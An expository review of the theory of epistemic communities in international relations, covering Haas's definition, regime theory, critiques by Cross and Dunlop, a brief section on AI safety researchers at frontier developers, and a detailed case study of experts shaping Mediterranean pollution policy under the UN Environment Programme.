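# Epistemic communities and technical experts in cooperation between states

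## Why states turn to experts when they cooperate

An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why governments sometimes accept common rules on matters that few of their ministers understand. The best-known cases are pollution in the Mediterranean and the treaty that protects the ozone layer, but researchers have also applied it to arms control, whaling, food aid and trade.

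Governments often do not know what they want on technical matters, although many theories of cooperation assume that they do and go on to explain how they get it. A trade minister considering a tariff can find out fairly quickly which industries will gain and which will lose. In the 1980s, a minister deciding what to do about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying ozone, had much less information. The ozone layer is invisible and lies seven to fifteen miles overhead. Whether a ban or inaction would hurt the country more depended on atmospheric chemistry that few politicians could judge.

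In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) argued that a growing number of problems fit this description, and that this makes theories that take interests as given less useful, because they don't explain where those interests come from. Part of Haas's answer is that they come from experts, who may tell officials outright what their country's interest is, or set out the important features of a problem and let the officials draw the conclusion. Officials in one country can then influence those in others, until several governments want compatible things.

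Demand for expert help grew as governments took on more work. According to figures Haas cites, 70 independent countries had 850 ministries in 1950, or about 12 each, and 140 countries had 2,500 by 1975, or nearly 18 each. The US federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. Between 1972 and 1982, the governments of 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. Haas acknowledged that hiring experts did not necessarily mean listening to them. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists had at best a slight and temporary influence, and governments had been no more willing to give up their autonomy in technical fields than in security.

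A government that knows the causes of a problem must also decide what it wants. The political scientist John Ruggie (1975), in *International responses to technology*, gave the example of fisheries, where the measure that produces the largest catch may also put people out of work. Scientists can establish what is happening to the fish, but choosing between a larger catch and jobs is a political decision. Haas accepted this. On this view, experts change what officials believe is at stake, but officials still decide who will be worse off.

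### Regimes, coordination and uncertainty

States that cooperate in one area over a long period usually do so within a regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in a given area of their relations, and most later scholars start from this definition. Principles are beliefs about fact, cause and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific acts, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out joint choices.

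The trade regime that developed after the Second World War had all four parts. Its members shared the principle that open trade makes economies more efficient and the norm that they owed one another equal treatment. Its rules bound them to particular tariff levels, and its procedure for changing those levels was to hold rounds of negotiation.

A regime makes further bargains easier to reach and does not change with every shift in power or interest, whereas an agreement may be a single bargain. Krasner takes an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In Korea and other limited wars, armies observed limits such as not bombing the enemy's sanctuaries. Jervis declined to call these limits a regime because the armies kept to them purely out of short-term calculation and behaved differently once the calculation changed.

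In Krasner's account, states can change a regime's rules or procedures and still keep the regime, but if they abandon its principles or norms, they replace or end it. People can disagree about which is happening. When the industrialized countries granted trade preferences to poorer ones, their representatives described the preferences as temporary exceptions to equal treatment, while speakers for the developing countries saw the start of a different regime based on redistribution. The distinction between principles and rules matters for the study of experts because principles include beliefs about fact and cause. Scientists who persuade governments that a chemical destroys ozone, or that fleets are catching fish faster than the stock can recover, are therefore helping to shape a regime's principles as well as its rules and procedures.

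Policy coordination means that governments adjust their policies to one another's for mutual benefit. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996), a review of research on regimes, gives the example of tariffs: states adopt common rules for dismantling them, and all gain in efficiency and growth. Governments sometimes coordinate tacitly, without a treaty. Better knowledge does not always lead to more coordination. Haas mentions attempts to coordinate policy on internationally traded commodities that collapsed after new research convinced the participants that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

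Uncertainty has two meanings in this literature, and the theory of epistemic communities depends on the distinction. Bargaining theorists mean that a government cannot be sure what other governments intend or whether they will keep their word. Haas means that a government cannot tell the likely results of its own choices. The social theorist Jon Elster observed that officials in this position can at most list the possible outcomes, without assigning probabilities to them.

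Uncertainty about what other states will do and uncertainty about how the world works call for different remedies. If two states agree to cut tariffs and each worries that the other will cheat, inspections or published statistics can ease the worry. But to estimate how much ozone would remain in fifty years if factories kept making CFCs, a government in 1980 needed people who understood the physical process and could interpret the evidence. Some problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. Cold War strategists had to guess at an adversary's intentions and reason about the effects of nuclear strategies that nobody could safely try out.

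### Two rival explanations

The oldest competing account explains cooperation by power. In its best-known version, hegemonic stability theory, one dominant state sets up a regime and bears the cost, and the regime weakens as that state declines. The economist Charles Kindleberger, whose work on the Great Depression gave rise to the theory, argued that a stable world economy needs a single stabilizer, a role that Britain and later the United States had played. Susan Strange, another scholar in this tradition, thought the word "regime" misleading because such arrangements break down as soon as bargaining power or perceptions of national interest shift. Hegemonic stability has not held up well as a general theory. Hasenclever and colleagues point to studies of the Arctic and of East-West relations in which researchers found several regimes with no dominant state behind them.

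Bargaining theorists, the most influential of whom is Robert Keohane, explain cooperation by common interests that states already recognize. Keohane started from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A regime helps states cooperate by making cheating easier to detect and more damaging to a state's reputation. Keohane took states' preferences as given.

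Haas thought that the distribution of power limits experts' influence, and he did not set out to refute either account. In the 1992 special issue, John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped plan the postwar economic order. Haas concluded from this case that experts could agree only on questions somewhat removed from the main political struggle. Hasenclever and colleagues likewise see this line of work as partly a complement to bargaining theory, since it explains how states come to want the things they bargain over.

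The accounts do conflict, however, over whether states sometimes redefine their interests while the distribution of power and wealth stays the same. Neither power nor fixed preferences could explain such a change, so a convincing example would be a serious problem for both rival accounts. Haas proposed a laborious but clear way to find one. Researchers would identify the members of an expert community and what they believed, follow their dealings with officials, and compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. They would also have to examine policy before and after the experts' involvement and ask what else could have produced the same result.

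### Where the term comes from

The idea of an epistemic community is older than the term. In 1935 Ludwik Fleck, a physician and biologist, described the "thought collective", a group whose members share a style of thinking. Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on scientific revolutions dealt with scientific communities, whose members share a paradigm, a set of beliefs and standards of method. The phrase "epistemic community" came from the sociologist Burkart Holzner. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) dates his first use of it to 1968, though the book it cites appeared in 1972.

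Ruggie took up the phrase in 1975 and combined it with the philosopher Michel Foucault's word "episteme", which Ruggie used to mean a dominant way of looking at social reality. He distinguished three levels at which states' joint behavior becomes institutionalized: epistemic communities, regimes and formal international organizations. His epistemic communities included groups of experts, but people who represent their states abroad also formed one. One of this community's unwritten rules was that a state should turn to collective arrangements only when it could not reach its goals without them. Ruggie also noticed that scientific and technical ways of thinking shaped cooperation while an issue remained at a low political level, but more traditional ones tended to take over once senior parts of government became involved, a pattern that later researchers have had to address.

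Cross credits Ernst Haas with introducing the concept to international relations, but the work she cites dates from 1977, two years after Ruggie's article. The order of publication may not mean much, because Ruggie had been Ernst Haas's student, and in 1975 the two were running a joint research project at Berkeley on scientific and technological regimes.

Ernst Haas's son, Peter, gave the term its present, narrower meaning. He applied it to pollution control in the Mediterranean in a 1989 article and then put together the special issue of 1992. He meant a specific, fairly small group of people, whose names a researcher might find on delegation lists or on background reports for diplomats, whereas Ruggie had written about broad outlooks and the roles that grow up around them. He also disagreed with his father about evidence. Ernst Haas wrote of experts who accept tests of their beliefs from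 outside their community, but Peter Haas doubted that universal tests were available and asked only that the members agree among themselves on how to judge a claim.

The 1992 issue covered seven groups. Peter Haas counted five of them as epistemic communities and thought the other two, the banking regulators and the postwar economists, only resembled one. Twenty years later, Cross found that the concept had developed little. Most researchers had studied one group at a time, usually of scientists, and many scholars had come to assume, wrongly in her view, that only scientists or technicians could form an epistemic community.

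### Experts who work for AI developers

Governments considering joint rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face the kind of uncertainty Haas described, since they cannot easily foresee what more capable systems will do or what a restriction would achieve. They might turn to specialists in AI safety research, the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many of these specialists work for frontier AI developers, the organizations that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the leading developers in the United States are private companies.

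Some writers want governments to nationalize such companies, which means taking them into state ownership. State control is a wider term that also covers direction by contract, secrecy rules or law, so a privately owned company can also be under state control.

The older literature gives reasons to expect that a change of employer would affect experts' part in cooperation between states, but does not settle in which direction. Haas notes that corporate atmospheric scientists in the ozone case held to their scientific beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs, so private employment does not necessarily silence an expert. He warned that scientists inside a bureaucracy are not immune to pressure from their institution, but he also expected experts to gain lasting influence by acquiring posts and authority in ministries and international secretariats. AI safety researchers employed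 by the state might be closer to the officials who negotiate with other countries, and might have less freedom to speak with colleagues in those countries.

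## What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. The members may come from different disciplines, but they must share principled beliefs, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. Many groups of experts that advise governments do not meet this definition.

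### The four parts of the definition

Principled beliefs are beliefs about what is worth protecting, and they give experts a reason to get involved in policy. In Haas's view, economists as a profession share methods and a body of knowledge but not principled beliefs. Keynesians, or the followers of one school of development economics, can form an epistemic community because they contribute steadily to projects that reflect their common views. Haas did not count a professional code of ethics as a set of principled beliefs, because a code applies to everyone in the profession, whatever they work on, while a community's ethical standards come from how its members approach a particular problem.

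Causal beliefs concern what produces a problem and how a given policy would affect it. Cross cites an example from the researcher Jeremy Youde. Until the late 1890s, scientists could not agree whether a microbe or foul vapors caused cholera. Once they agreed, governments were able to adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time. Other groups have no expert causal beliefs. Cross would not call a group of "Free Tibet" activists an epistemic community, because they act from moral conviction rather than professional expertise, though they may take advice from human rights lawyers who do form one.

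Tests of validity are the standards experts themselves use to decide what counts as knowledge. Dunlop (2000), defending Haas against one of his critics in *Epistemic Communities*, mentions debate, repeated testing and peer review. The tests need not be scientific. Nukhet Sandal, whose work Cross describes, argued that Protestant leaders in South Africa and Catholic leaders in Northern Ireland formed epistemic communities. They had rigorous training in accepted methods of interpreting scripture and debated their interpretations in journals and at conferences.

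Experts can also weigh the same evidence differently. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) describes experts in the European Union and the United States who drew contrasting conclusions from the same research on growth hormones and on rbST, a biotechnology product used to raise milk production. She treats them as separate epistemic communities.

A policy aim, which Haas called a "common policy enterprise", is a set of practices directed at common problems, presumably in the belief that people will be better off as a result. In the 1992 special issue, William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis studied a network of officials, lawyers, academics, journalists and industry specialists who wanted international trade rules to cover services as well as goods. Governments at first thought this risky, but the experts persuaded them. Political scientists at the annual conference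 of the International Studies Association also have expertise but, as Cross notes, they agree on little about policy. A smaller group among them might still qualify as an epistemic community.

### Disciplines, interest groups and bureaucracies

Haas used two grids to separate epistemic communities from the groups that work alongside them. One sorts groups by whether their members share causal beliefs and whether they share principled beliefs. The other sorts them by whether they have an agreed knowledge base and whether they have common interests.

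| Group | Causal beliefs | Principled beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Disciplines and professions | Shared | Not shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | Not shared | Shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
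| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

For an epistemic community, "interests" here means the policy aim. Tests of validity have no separate column, although experts could hardly agree on a knowledge base without them. The columns for causal beliefs and knowledge base match in every row, so the second grid adds only the distinction between coalitions of bureaucrats who want the same thing and agencies or legislators who do not.

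Members of a discipline agree about much of what they know but may want quite different things from governments. They often form short alliances with an epistemic community over research that interests both. According to Haas, a bureaucracy works largely to preserve its mission and budget, whereas members of an epistemic community apply their knowledge to a problem they care about. He expected these members to follow their beliefs despite pressure to give advice that would suit senior officials or help their own careers.

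The table is least convincing on interest groups. The managers of an industry may agree completely about what a new tax would do to their sales, and that is a causal belief. If interest groups can have causal beliefs, they must differ from epistemic communities in how much their position depends on those beliefs.

### The withdrawal test

Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. He had in mind cases such as whaling, where whale scientists, industry managers and environmentalists all tried to influence the same rules.

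When members face evidence that challenges their ideas, they first argue among themselves, and may refine those ideas and reach a new consensus. As Dunlop reads the theory, they would withhold their advice only if they could not settle the matter. She quotes a milder version from Haas's 1990 book on the Mediterranean, in which the experts would "retract their advice or suspend judgement".

If measurements had shown that chlorine from CFCs never reached the ozone layer, chemists who had urged a ban to protect the layer would have had no reason left to want one. A company that sold a substitute for CFCs would still have wanted the ban and would have looked for another argument for it.

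The test is hard to apply in advance because it depends on what people would do in a situation that may never arise. An observer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the members' record. If they changed their advice when an earlier finding went against them, they will probably do so again. It also helps to know how they behave when professional judgment and personal conviction conflict. Haas mentions C. Everett Koop, a US surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. Haas also cites a Catholic priest, trained in carbon dating, who offered evidence against the claim that the Turin shroud was Christ's.

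For experts who use formal models, Haas proposed identifying the members of a community by checking whether the main variables and equations in their models agree. An observer could also work out which result would reverse the experts' recommendation and ask them in advance whether they would accept it. A yes would still be weak evidence, since an interest group could just as easily give the same answer. The experts also set their own tests of validity, so they decide whether a finding counts against them.

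Haas himself observed that ties among the members give them moral support for unpopular beliefs and discourage them from recanting later, which makes withdrawal less likely. The same friendships that keep a community going through years of neglect could keep it going after the evidence has turned against its beliefs. An observer can therefore judge in advance whether a group is more or less likely to withdraw, but cannot be sure.

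### Agreement and truth

Experts can satisfy every part of the definition and still be wrong, since Haas wanted to explain the influence of their advice, whether or not it was correct. He believed the world exists independently of the people who study it, but that they have no direct access to it and describe it in categories that societies create. Experts can reach temporary agreement, which may become more accurate as they keep testing it.

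David Toke accused Peter Haas of presenting scientists as people who reveal the truth to governments. Dunlop answered with the ozone case, in which scientists pressed their hypothesis about CFCs before anyone had confirmed it, arguing that the damage might be irreversible by the time proof arrived. In *Learning to Learn* (Haas and Haas 1995), Haas and his father expected any consensus to be challenged before long. They guessed that an international order built on one might stay stable for perhaps a decade.

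This lets a researcher study how experts changed a policy without first deciding whether they were right. It also means a government cannot use the theory to decide which experts to believe.

Ernst Haas wanted outside tests of experts' claims because he hoped to show that collective decisions become more rational over time, possibly with experts' help. For this, experts and officials need a shared way to test claims. Peter Haas doubted that outsiders could identify or apply the experts' standards, even if they accepted that such standards exist. In their 1995 article, Haas and Haas took a middle position. They counted knowledge as consensual when the relevant profession generally accepts it as true and has reached it by principles that society widely accepts.

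Tests based only on a group's internal standards would admit groups that most people would want to exclude, such as astrologers, who have standards for a good horoscope. Peter Haas's definition may exclude them because it also requires recognized expertise, and recognition has to come from outside the group. Cross puts more weight on outside recognition. In her view, expertise has authority only because society grants it, and politicians cannot always tell real scientists from people who claim to be scientists.

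### Stronger and weaker communities

Much of the research that followed the 1992 issue treated an epistemic community as something that either exists or does not. Cross argued in 2013 that communities can be strong or weak, and that their strength depends largely on how well the members hold together. She proposed to measure this cohesion by looking at four things:

- **Selection and training.** Stiff competition for posts and long training raise the level of expertise and make outsiders more likely to recognize it. They also give members a common background, especially where standards are the same across borders.
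- **Meetings.** Members who often meet face to face form stronger ties. Informal meetings in small groups are particularly useful.
- **Professional norms.** Shared habits of procedure and consensus-building help members to compromise when they disagree about substance.
- **Common culture.** Members identify with one another and have a sense of purpose and heritage that goes beyond team spirit.

A group can be weak on one of these and still qualify, because Cross looks at their combined strength and sets no minimum for any of them. She thinks professionalism, not science, holds communities together, so she accepts that diplomats, judges and generals can form them. Her claim that cohesive groups are more persuasive is a hypothesis, which she supports mainly with her own research on European officials.

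Without a minimum, it is hard to say when a weak community stops being one. How the members come to agree is a more serious problem. Cross suggests that strong social ties can help them overcome an initial disagreement on substance. In Haas's definition, they should agree because a claim has passed their tests. If loyalty or deference produced the agreement, officials would hear confident, unanimous advice and overestimate the evidence behind it. This could happen, since a study of legal scholars by van Waarden and Drahos, cited in Dunlop's chapter, found a hierarchy in which it mattered who made a point as well as what the point was.

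### Which part does the work

Dunlop objected in 2000 that Haas lists four parts without saying which is most important. She contrasted his theory with Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, a theory about alliances in policymaking, which identifies a "deep core" of beliefs that matter more than the rest.

James Sebenius argued in the 1992 issue that experts gain influence by bargaining, trying to turn the people who already agree with them into a winning coalition. The definition of an epistemic community does not specify whether experts could change their policy aim and keep their other beliefs, so it is not enough to predict how far they will compromise to gain allies.

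Haas wrote that the combination of all four parts of his definition sets epistemic communities apart. That is enough to identify them, but it does not help when the parts conflict, for example when members still agree about causes but no longer agree about policy.

Dunlop found an implied ranking in Haas's work. Causal beliefs and tests of validity seem to come first, because without them the group loses its authority. However, the table above shows that causal beliefs and agreed knowledge separate an epistemic community from an interest group but not from a discipline, which has both. Only principled beliefs and a policy aim separate a community from a discipline. Some survey evidence also suggests that knowledge alone does not determine experts' policy preferences. Dunlop's chapter describes a survey of American and European nuclear scientists by Mitchell and colleagues, who concluded that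 the scientists' policy preferences depended partly on their left-right values and their country.

In later work, which she summarizes in the 2011 chapter, Dunlop sorted the parts into means and ends. The means are principled beliefs, causal beliefs and tests of validity, which make up the knowledge that informs a policy, and the end is the policy aim. An observer can then ask whether officials or experts control each. When European leaders appointed the Delors Committee to plan a monetary union, they had already chosen the end and wanted experts to supply the means. The scheme suits such cases well. But it counts principled beliefs as means, although beliefs about what is worth protecting surely bear on ends, and it does not rank the three means.

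Cross would call professionalism the central feature of an epistemic community. Professionalism may explain why officials listen to one group and ignore another, but it cannot explain what the group advises, since equally cohesive groups can want opposite things.

None of these replies identifies a single core, and there may not be one. It seems more likely that each part explains something different. Causal beliefs and tests of validity give experts their authority, principled beliefs give them a reason to get involved, and the policy aim determines what they ask of governments. Dunlop wanted researchers to find out which part matters most under particular conditions, such as political uncertainty or bad press, but few have tried. In 2011 she found 638 works in 54 disciplines that cited Haas's essay, but these works rarely used the four parts to identify a community. More often they applied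 the term loosely to any experts who gave policy advice.

### Government employees and national communities

The definition does not restrict who employs the members. Cross notes that epistemic communities often exist inside governments, where they have easier access to decision-makers. In her view, it also does not matter who brought the experts together. The European Commission sometimes convenes panels of "wise men", which can become epistemic communities if their members take the initiative.

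An epistemic community inside a ministry can look much like an ordinary committee. To tell the two apart, Cross recommends asking the members, and the people who deal with them, whether the members trained or worked together before, meet informally outside work, and have professional norms that do not depend on their current posts. Another sign of an epistemic community is that the committee produces more than its formal task requires.

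Dunlop's chapter distinguishes communities that form among researchers from "governmental" ones, whose members officials select, sometimes to justify a decision they have already made. One of her examples is the group of British and American economists who helped plan the postwar order. Haas thought this group only resembled an epistemic community. Researchers have also disagreed about whether central bankers qualify. The 1992 issue included a study of them but did not count them as an epistemic community, while *Knowledge, power and monetary bargaining*, a later article on European monetary union, does.

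Experts whom officials choose for their conclusions may well meet all four parts of the definition. The withdrawal test is harder for them to pass, because the officials would have no further use for them if they retracted their advice, which gives them a strong incentive not to.

A community may also exist within a single country. Dunlop finds that this is common, and the 1992 issue covered separate American and Soviet communities of arms control experts. Haas explained that a national community can become transnational as its ideas spread through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts. The members do not need a formal organization or regular meetings. He saw strong evidence of a transnational community when people in different countries work together toward the same policy and no material interest binds them.

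Ideas can also cross borders through governments, when officials in one state adopt a community's ideas and then persuade officials elsewhere. Adler and Haas (1992) add in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* that a community's influence lasts mainly through the institutions it helps to create.

Haas expected transnational communities to have a stronger and more lasting influence than national ones, because their members can promote the same policy in several capitals at once. Experts who agree only with colleagues at home may make cooperation harder. In the disputes over growth hormones and rbST that Dunlop studied, American and European officials each used advice from their own epistemic community to justify different policies.

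## How experts inside ministries changed Mediterranean pollution policy

The Mediterranean is almost enclosed by land, and its water takes 80 years or more to renew. In 1975 sixteen of its coastal countries agreed on a Mediterranean Action Plan, as Costa recounts in *Environmental Cooperation in the Mediterranean*. They did so under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), then three years old. In 1976 Mediterranean governments adopted the Barcelona Convention, the treaty that gives the plan its legal form, and two protocols, one on dumping from ships and aircraft and one on oil spills and other emergencies.

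A government can easily sign a treaty and then ignore it. Haas wanted to explain why several Mediterranean governments instead adopted pollution controls at home, including some they had opposed. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), he argued that the Mediterranean Action Plan had empowered an epistemic community, whose members then led their governments to pursue new objectives.

### Why the source of the pollution mattered

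Haas estimated that about 85% of the pollution came from land and that the sewage treatment the region needed would cost $10 to 15 billion. Both figures made cooperation harder. The pollution people noticed in the early 1970s was oil, which left tar on the beaches and seemed to come from tankers. Governments could deal with tankers through shipping rules, but to reduce pollution from land, each government would have to build sewage works and regulate its own factories and farms. Marseille alone spent $200 million on a treatment system, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). This gave countries that were just starting to industrialize a reason to resist, and Algeria and Egypt did at first.

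### Uncertainty, interpretation, institutionalization

Haas's explanation has three steps. The first is uncertainty, in which officials face a problem they do not understand and look for advice. The second is interpretation, in which experts tell them what the problem consists of and what might help. The third is institutionalization, in which the experts gain lasting influence and their views pass into laws, budgets and routines. This last step depends on bureaucratic consolidation, in which experts gain lasting posts and authority inside ministries or international secretariats.

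Debris, oil films and the smell of sewage clearly showed that the Mediterranean was polluted. But scientists had not agreed on the sources or the remedy, as Kütting (2000) points out in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*.

UNEP and other UN agencies estimated in a study called MED X that up to 80% of marine pollution came from activities on land. This alarmed governments, although the evidence for it was poor. According to Frantzi's doctoral thesis on the plan, *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2007), the first report, published in 1978, relied on a rapid assessment method instead of measurements, and errors later led to its withdrawal. Governments relied on this rough estimate when they signed a protocol on land-based pollution in 1980. UNEP published a report with the same title in 1984,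 and later studies also found that land was the main source.

The 1980 protocol came into force in 1983, a permanent program monitored pollution, and scientists moved into national ministries. Haas considered the scientists' move the most important form of institutionalization, because a protocol has little effect unless someone inside each government wants to carry it out.

### How the UN Environment Programme built the network

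According to Kütting, the region had almost no marine science base when the plan began, and the shortage was worst in the south. UNEP therefore had to create much of the scientific community that was to advise governments.

UNEP began by defining pollution broadly. Its program covered sewage, metals, pesticides and industrial chemicals as well as oil, so microbiologists and chemists from any coastal country could find work in it. A program limited to oil would have had room for only a few specialists and would have mattered most to countries near the tanker routes. The broad definition also made it difficult to leave land-based pollution off the agenda.

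UNEP then supplied equipment and training to laboratories that lacked them. Measurements from different laboratories are of little use together unless the methods are comparable, so the International Atomic Energy Agency's marine laboratory in Monaco ran exercises in which laboratories analyzed samples blind and compared their results. This gave chemists in very different countries a shared way to check whether their measurements were valid.

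Research money gave scientists a reason to stay involved. UNEP and its partners started with seven pilot projects in 1975 and added several more. Governments named national research centers to take part, and UNEP directed its resources to the countries that needed them most.

UNEP also invited scientists to meetings as individuals rather than as government representatives, so an Egyptian chemist could agree with a French one about the effects of mercury without committing Egypt to anything. This was particularly useful because some governments in the region barely spoke to each other. The plan's members included Israel and Syria, as well as Greece and Turkey.

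The first phase did more to build a network of scientists than to establish facts about the sea. Kütting, drawing on Haas's 1990 book about the plan, reports that the participants had agreed on 13 projects by 1976 but completed only two. France blocked money for studies that might have weakened its position in the talks on land-based pollution, where governments were arguing over which pollutants to cover and how they reached the sea. The planned work on airborne pollutants was among the unfinished studies. A government that funded the research could thus stop experts from investigating a question. The legal scholar Evangelos Raftopoulos, whom Frantzi cites, still judged this phase largely successful in passing technology and skills to poorer countries.

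Mediterranean governments were setting up environment ministries and agencies in the same years and needed staff who understood pollution. In countries with few marine scientists, those who had worked on UNEP's projects were obvious candidates. Some took posts in the new bodies, and some returned to the negotiations as national delegates. In these roles they could press for stronger international rules and matching domestic policies.

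Experts also worked in UNEP's Athens office for the plan. Its senior marine scientist in 1986 was Ljubomir Jeftic, a Yugoslav who had worked at research institutions in Zagreb, Warsaw and the United States. *Mediterranean Sea Becoming Cleaner* (Ress 1986) describes a ten-year program that Jeftic and his colleagues had just arranged to assess every substance listed in the protocol on land-based pollution and propose measures against it. By then, the secretariat's scientists were preparing proposals for governments as well as collecting data.

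### Algeria, Egypt, Italy and France

Haas conducted more than ninety interviews and compared countries that had accepted the same plan but differed in how far experts had entered government. His best evidence comes from Algeria and Egypt, which both reversed their opposition to controls on land-based pollution after marine scientists entered government. The controls were still expensive, but the governments now had officials who believed that pollution was doing serious damage and knew what could be done about it. According to Ress, by 1986 Algeria was one of seven countries with a national monitoring program under way and Egypt had a new one, while France, Italy, Spain and Monaco were still preparing theirs.

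It is hard to say exactly when Egypt changed its position. *Filthy 'Blue Med.' to get a clean-up*, a 1980 newspaper report, names Egypt, Syria and Albania as the only countries that would not support a resolution on clean-up spending at a UN conference in Athens. According to the report, 15 countries attended. The Mediterranean had 18 coastal states at the time, so these three may simply have stayed away.

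Italy had far more marine scientists than most countries on the southern shore, but for years it had no active environment ministry. Haas used the case to distinguish expertise from authority. Italian scientists could publish findings and attend UNEP's meetings, but they had no strong department to turn their advice into policy.

Scientists served on French delegations, but they had to telephone the foreign ministry to get compromises approved. A researcher who looked only at the list of delegates would overestimate the scientists' influence. The French case suggests a distinction between experts who advise a government on the substance of a rule and experts who can commit the government to it, a power that French diplomats kept for themselves.

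### Coercion, public opinion and foreseen benefits

Haas considered whether French pressure, rather than the experts, could have produced the same changes. France was the country best able to pressure its neighbors, and Algeria depended heavily on trade with it. But France's share of Algerian trade fell from 27.6% to 17.3% while Algeria was becoming more cooperative. If French pressure had been the cause, Algerian support should have weakened as Algeria's dependence on French trade fell.

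This is good evidence that France did not simply coerce Algeria, although 17.3% is still a large share of trade for one partner, and the two countries had other links. France also had power that the trade figures do not measure. As the blocked research projects show, it could limit what the experts studied, even if it could not make Algeria accept their conclusions.

Haas also rejected public opinion as the general explanation. Algeria was a one-party state, where environmental campaigners had few means of forcing the government to act. On the northern shore, public demand probably mattered more. The Los Angeles Times credited demand for clean beaches with contributing to several successes, and listed new treatment plants in Nice and Genoa. Local business interests could have a similar effect, even without advice from an epistemic community. Ress describes a dispute in Yugoslavia, where the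 town of Neum planned to discharge sewage from new hotels into a bay in which Dubrovnik wanted to breed shellfish. The two towns settled on a 17-kilometer pipeline to the open Adriatic, at a cost of $5 million instead of $1.5 million.

Haas disputes the remaining explanation, which bargaining theorists would expect, that governments created the plan to obtain benefits they foresaw. He argues that important objectives emerged only after the plan existed. Algeria and Egypt opposed controls on land-based pollution, so they could not have joined to get them. They may well have wanted the equipment and research money, which any government could foresee. That would explain why they took part in the research, but not why they later accepted controls on their own cities and industries.

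### Is a ministry a cause or a sign?

A government that has decided to clean up its coast will need a ministry to do the work, and will probably hire marine scientists to staff it. Those experts would then be carrying out a decision that someone else had already made, and Haas's comparison would still show the best compliance in the countries where experts held the most posts.

In Haas's account, the scientists entered the Algerian and Egyptian governments before the policy reversals, which is some evidence that they influenced them. However, a government can decide on a new policy well before announcing it, and may appoint experts to prepare for it.

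The reason a ministry was founded helps show whether its experts changed policy. Some Mediterranean governments were probably following the worldwide trend toward environmental agencies and had not yet decided to spend large sums on sewage. If such a government then staffed its new agency with available marine scientists, and its policy on the Mediterranean later changed, the scientists are a plausible cause. But governments that were copying one another's ministries may also have been copying one another's pollution laws, which could explain the change instead.

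France and Italy show that a country could begin to act without the mechanism Haas described. *Cleaning up a badly fouled sea*, a newspaper report from 1977, says France had built about 150 sewage works since 1971, so construction began four years before the plan. It also mentions an Italian law that provided for sewage plants throughout the country, at a time when Italy had no active environment ministry. National experts may have influenced both decisions, but UNEP's network cannot have started the French program.

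The wording of the 1980 protocol is another reason for caution. Kütting notes that its lists of regulated substances were based on European Community law and rules for the northeast Atlantic. Mediterranean research therefore did not determine which substances the protocol covered. Scientists in the network may still have recommended these lists, and borrowing from a neighboring region can be sensible when local data are scarce.

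Haas's argument is therefore much more convincing for Algeria and Egypt than for France. In the two southern countries, the experts had the opportunity to change policy, the order of events fits his argument, and the main alternative explanations fit less well. But two reversals are little evidence for a general theory, especially since UNEP was also providing money and equipment. The experts probably mattered in Algeria and Egypt, but the comparison doesn't establish what either government would have done without their involvement.

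### What the beaches show

Between 1976 and 1986 the share of Mediterranean beaches that were unsafe for swimming fell from about 33% to 20%, a large improvement if the figures are comparable. Sewage treatment also seems to have improved. Ress quotes Aldo Manos, the director of the plan's coordinating unit, as saying that at least 30% of the region's municipal sewage was properly treated, compared with barely 10% a few years earlier.

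It is doubtful that the beach figures are comparable. In the same note, Ress, who worked for UNEP, quotes Jeftic as saying that Mediterranean governments first agreed on common criteria for bathing water in 1985. A beach that one country classed as unsafe in 1976 might have passed in another. Some of the fall could come from differences in how people tested the water or which beaches they tested.

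Beach tests also measure only part of the problem. The 1985 criteria set a limit on bacteria from human waste, so a beach could pass while fish nearby contained mercury. A longer pipe can make a town's beach safer by carrying sewage farther out, but it does not remove metals or other lasting pollutants. Manos counted sewage as dealt with when it had been "properly treated and piped out to sea".

Even a reliably measured fall in pollution would not show that the experts caused it. France was already building sewage works, tourist towns had their own reasons to want clean water, and some countries received foreign aid. Figures for each country, unlike the regional average, would let a researcher check whether beaches improved faster where experts had entered government.

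### The plan in operation

Later researchers were more critical, partly because they looked for different evidence. Haas had looked mainly at whether governments changed their policies, while Kütting asked whether those policies could make the sea cleaner. Kütting concluded that the plan might be a political success but had not produced a matching environmental improvement. The 1980 protocol provided for governments to adopt emission guidelines gradually but set no emission limits itself. The first two protocols did not cover routine oil discharges by tankers, although their designers were mainly concerned about oil. An existing shipping convention did cover these discharges, but several Mediterranean states had not joined it.

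Kütting also found that the monitoring program had little effect on policy, regardless of the quality of its results. Governments received the findings but did not act on them. This directly challenges the second step in Haas's chain, since experts cannot influence a government by interpreting a problem if officials ignore their interpretation.

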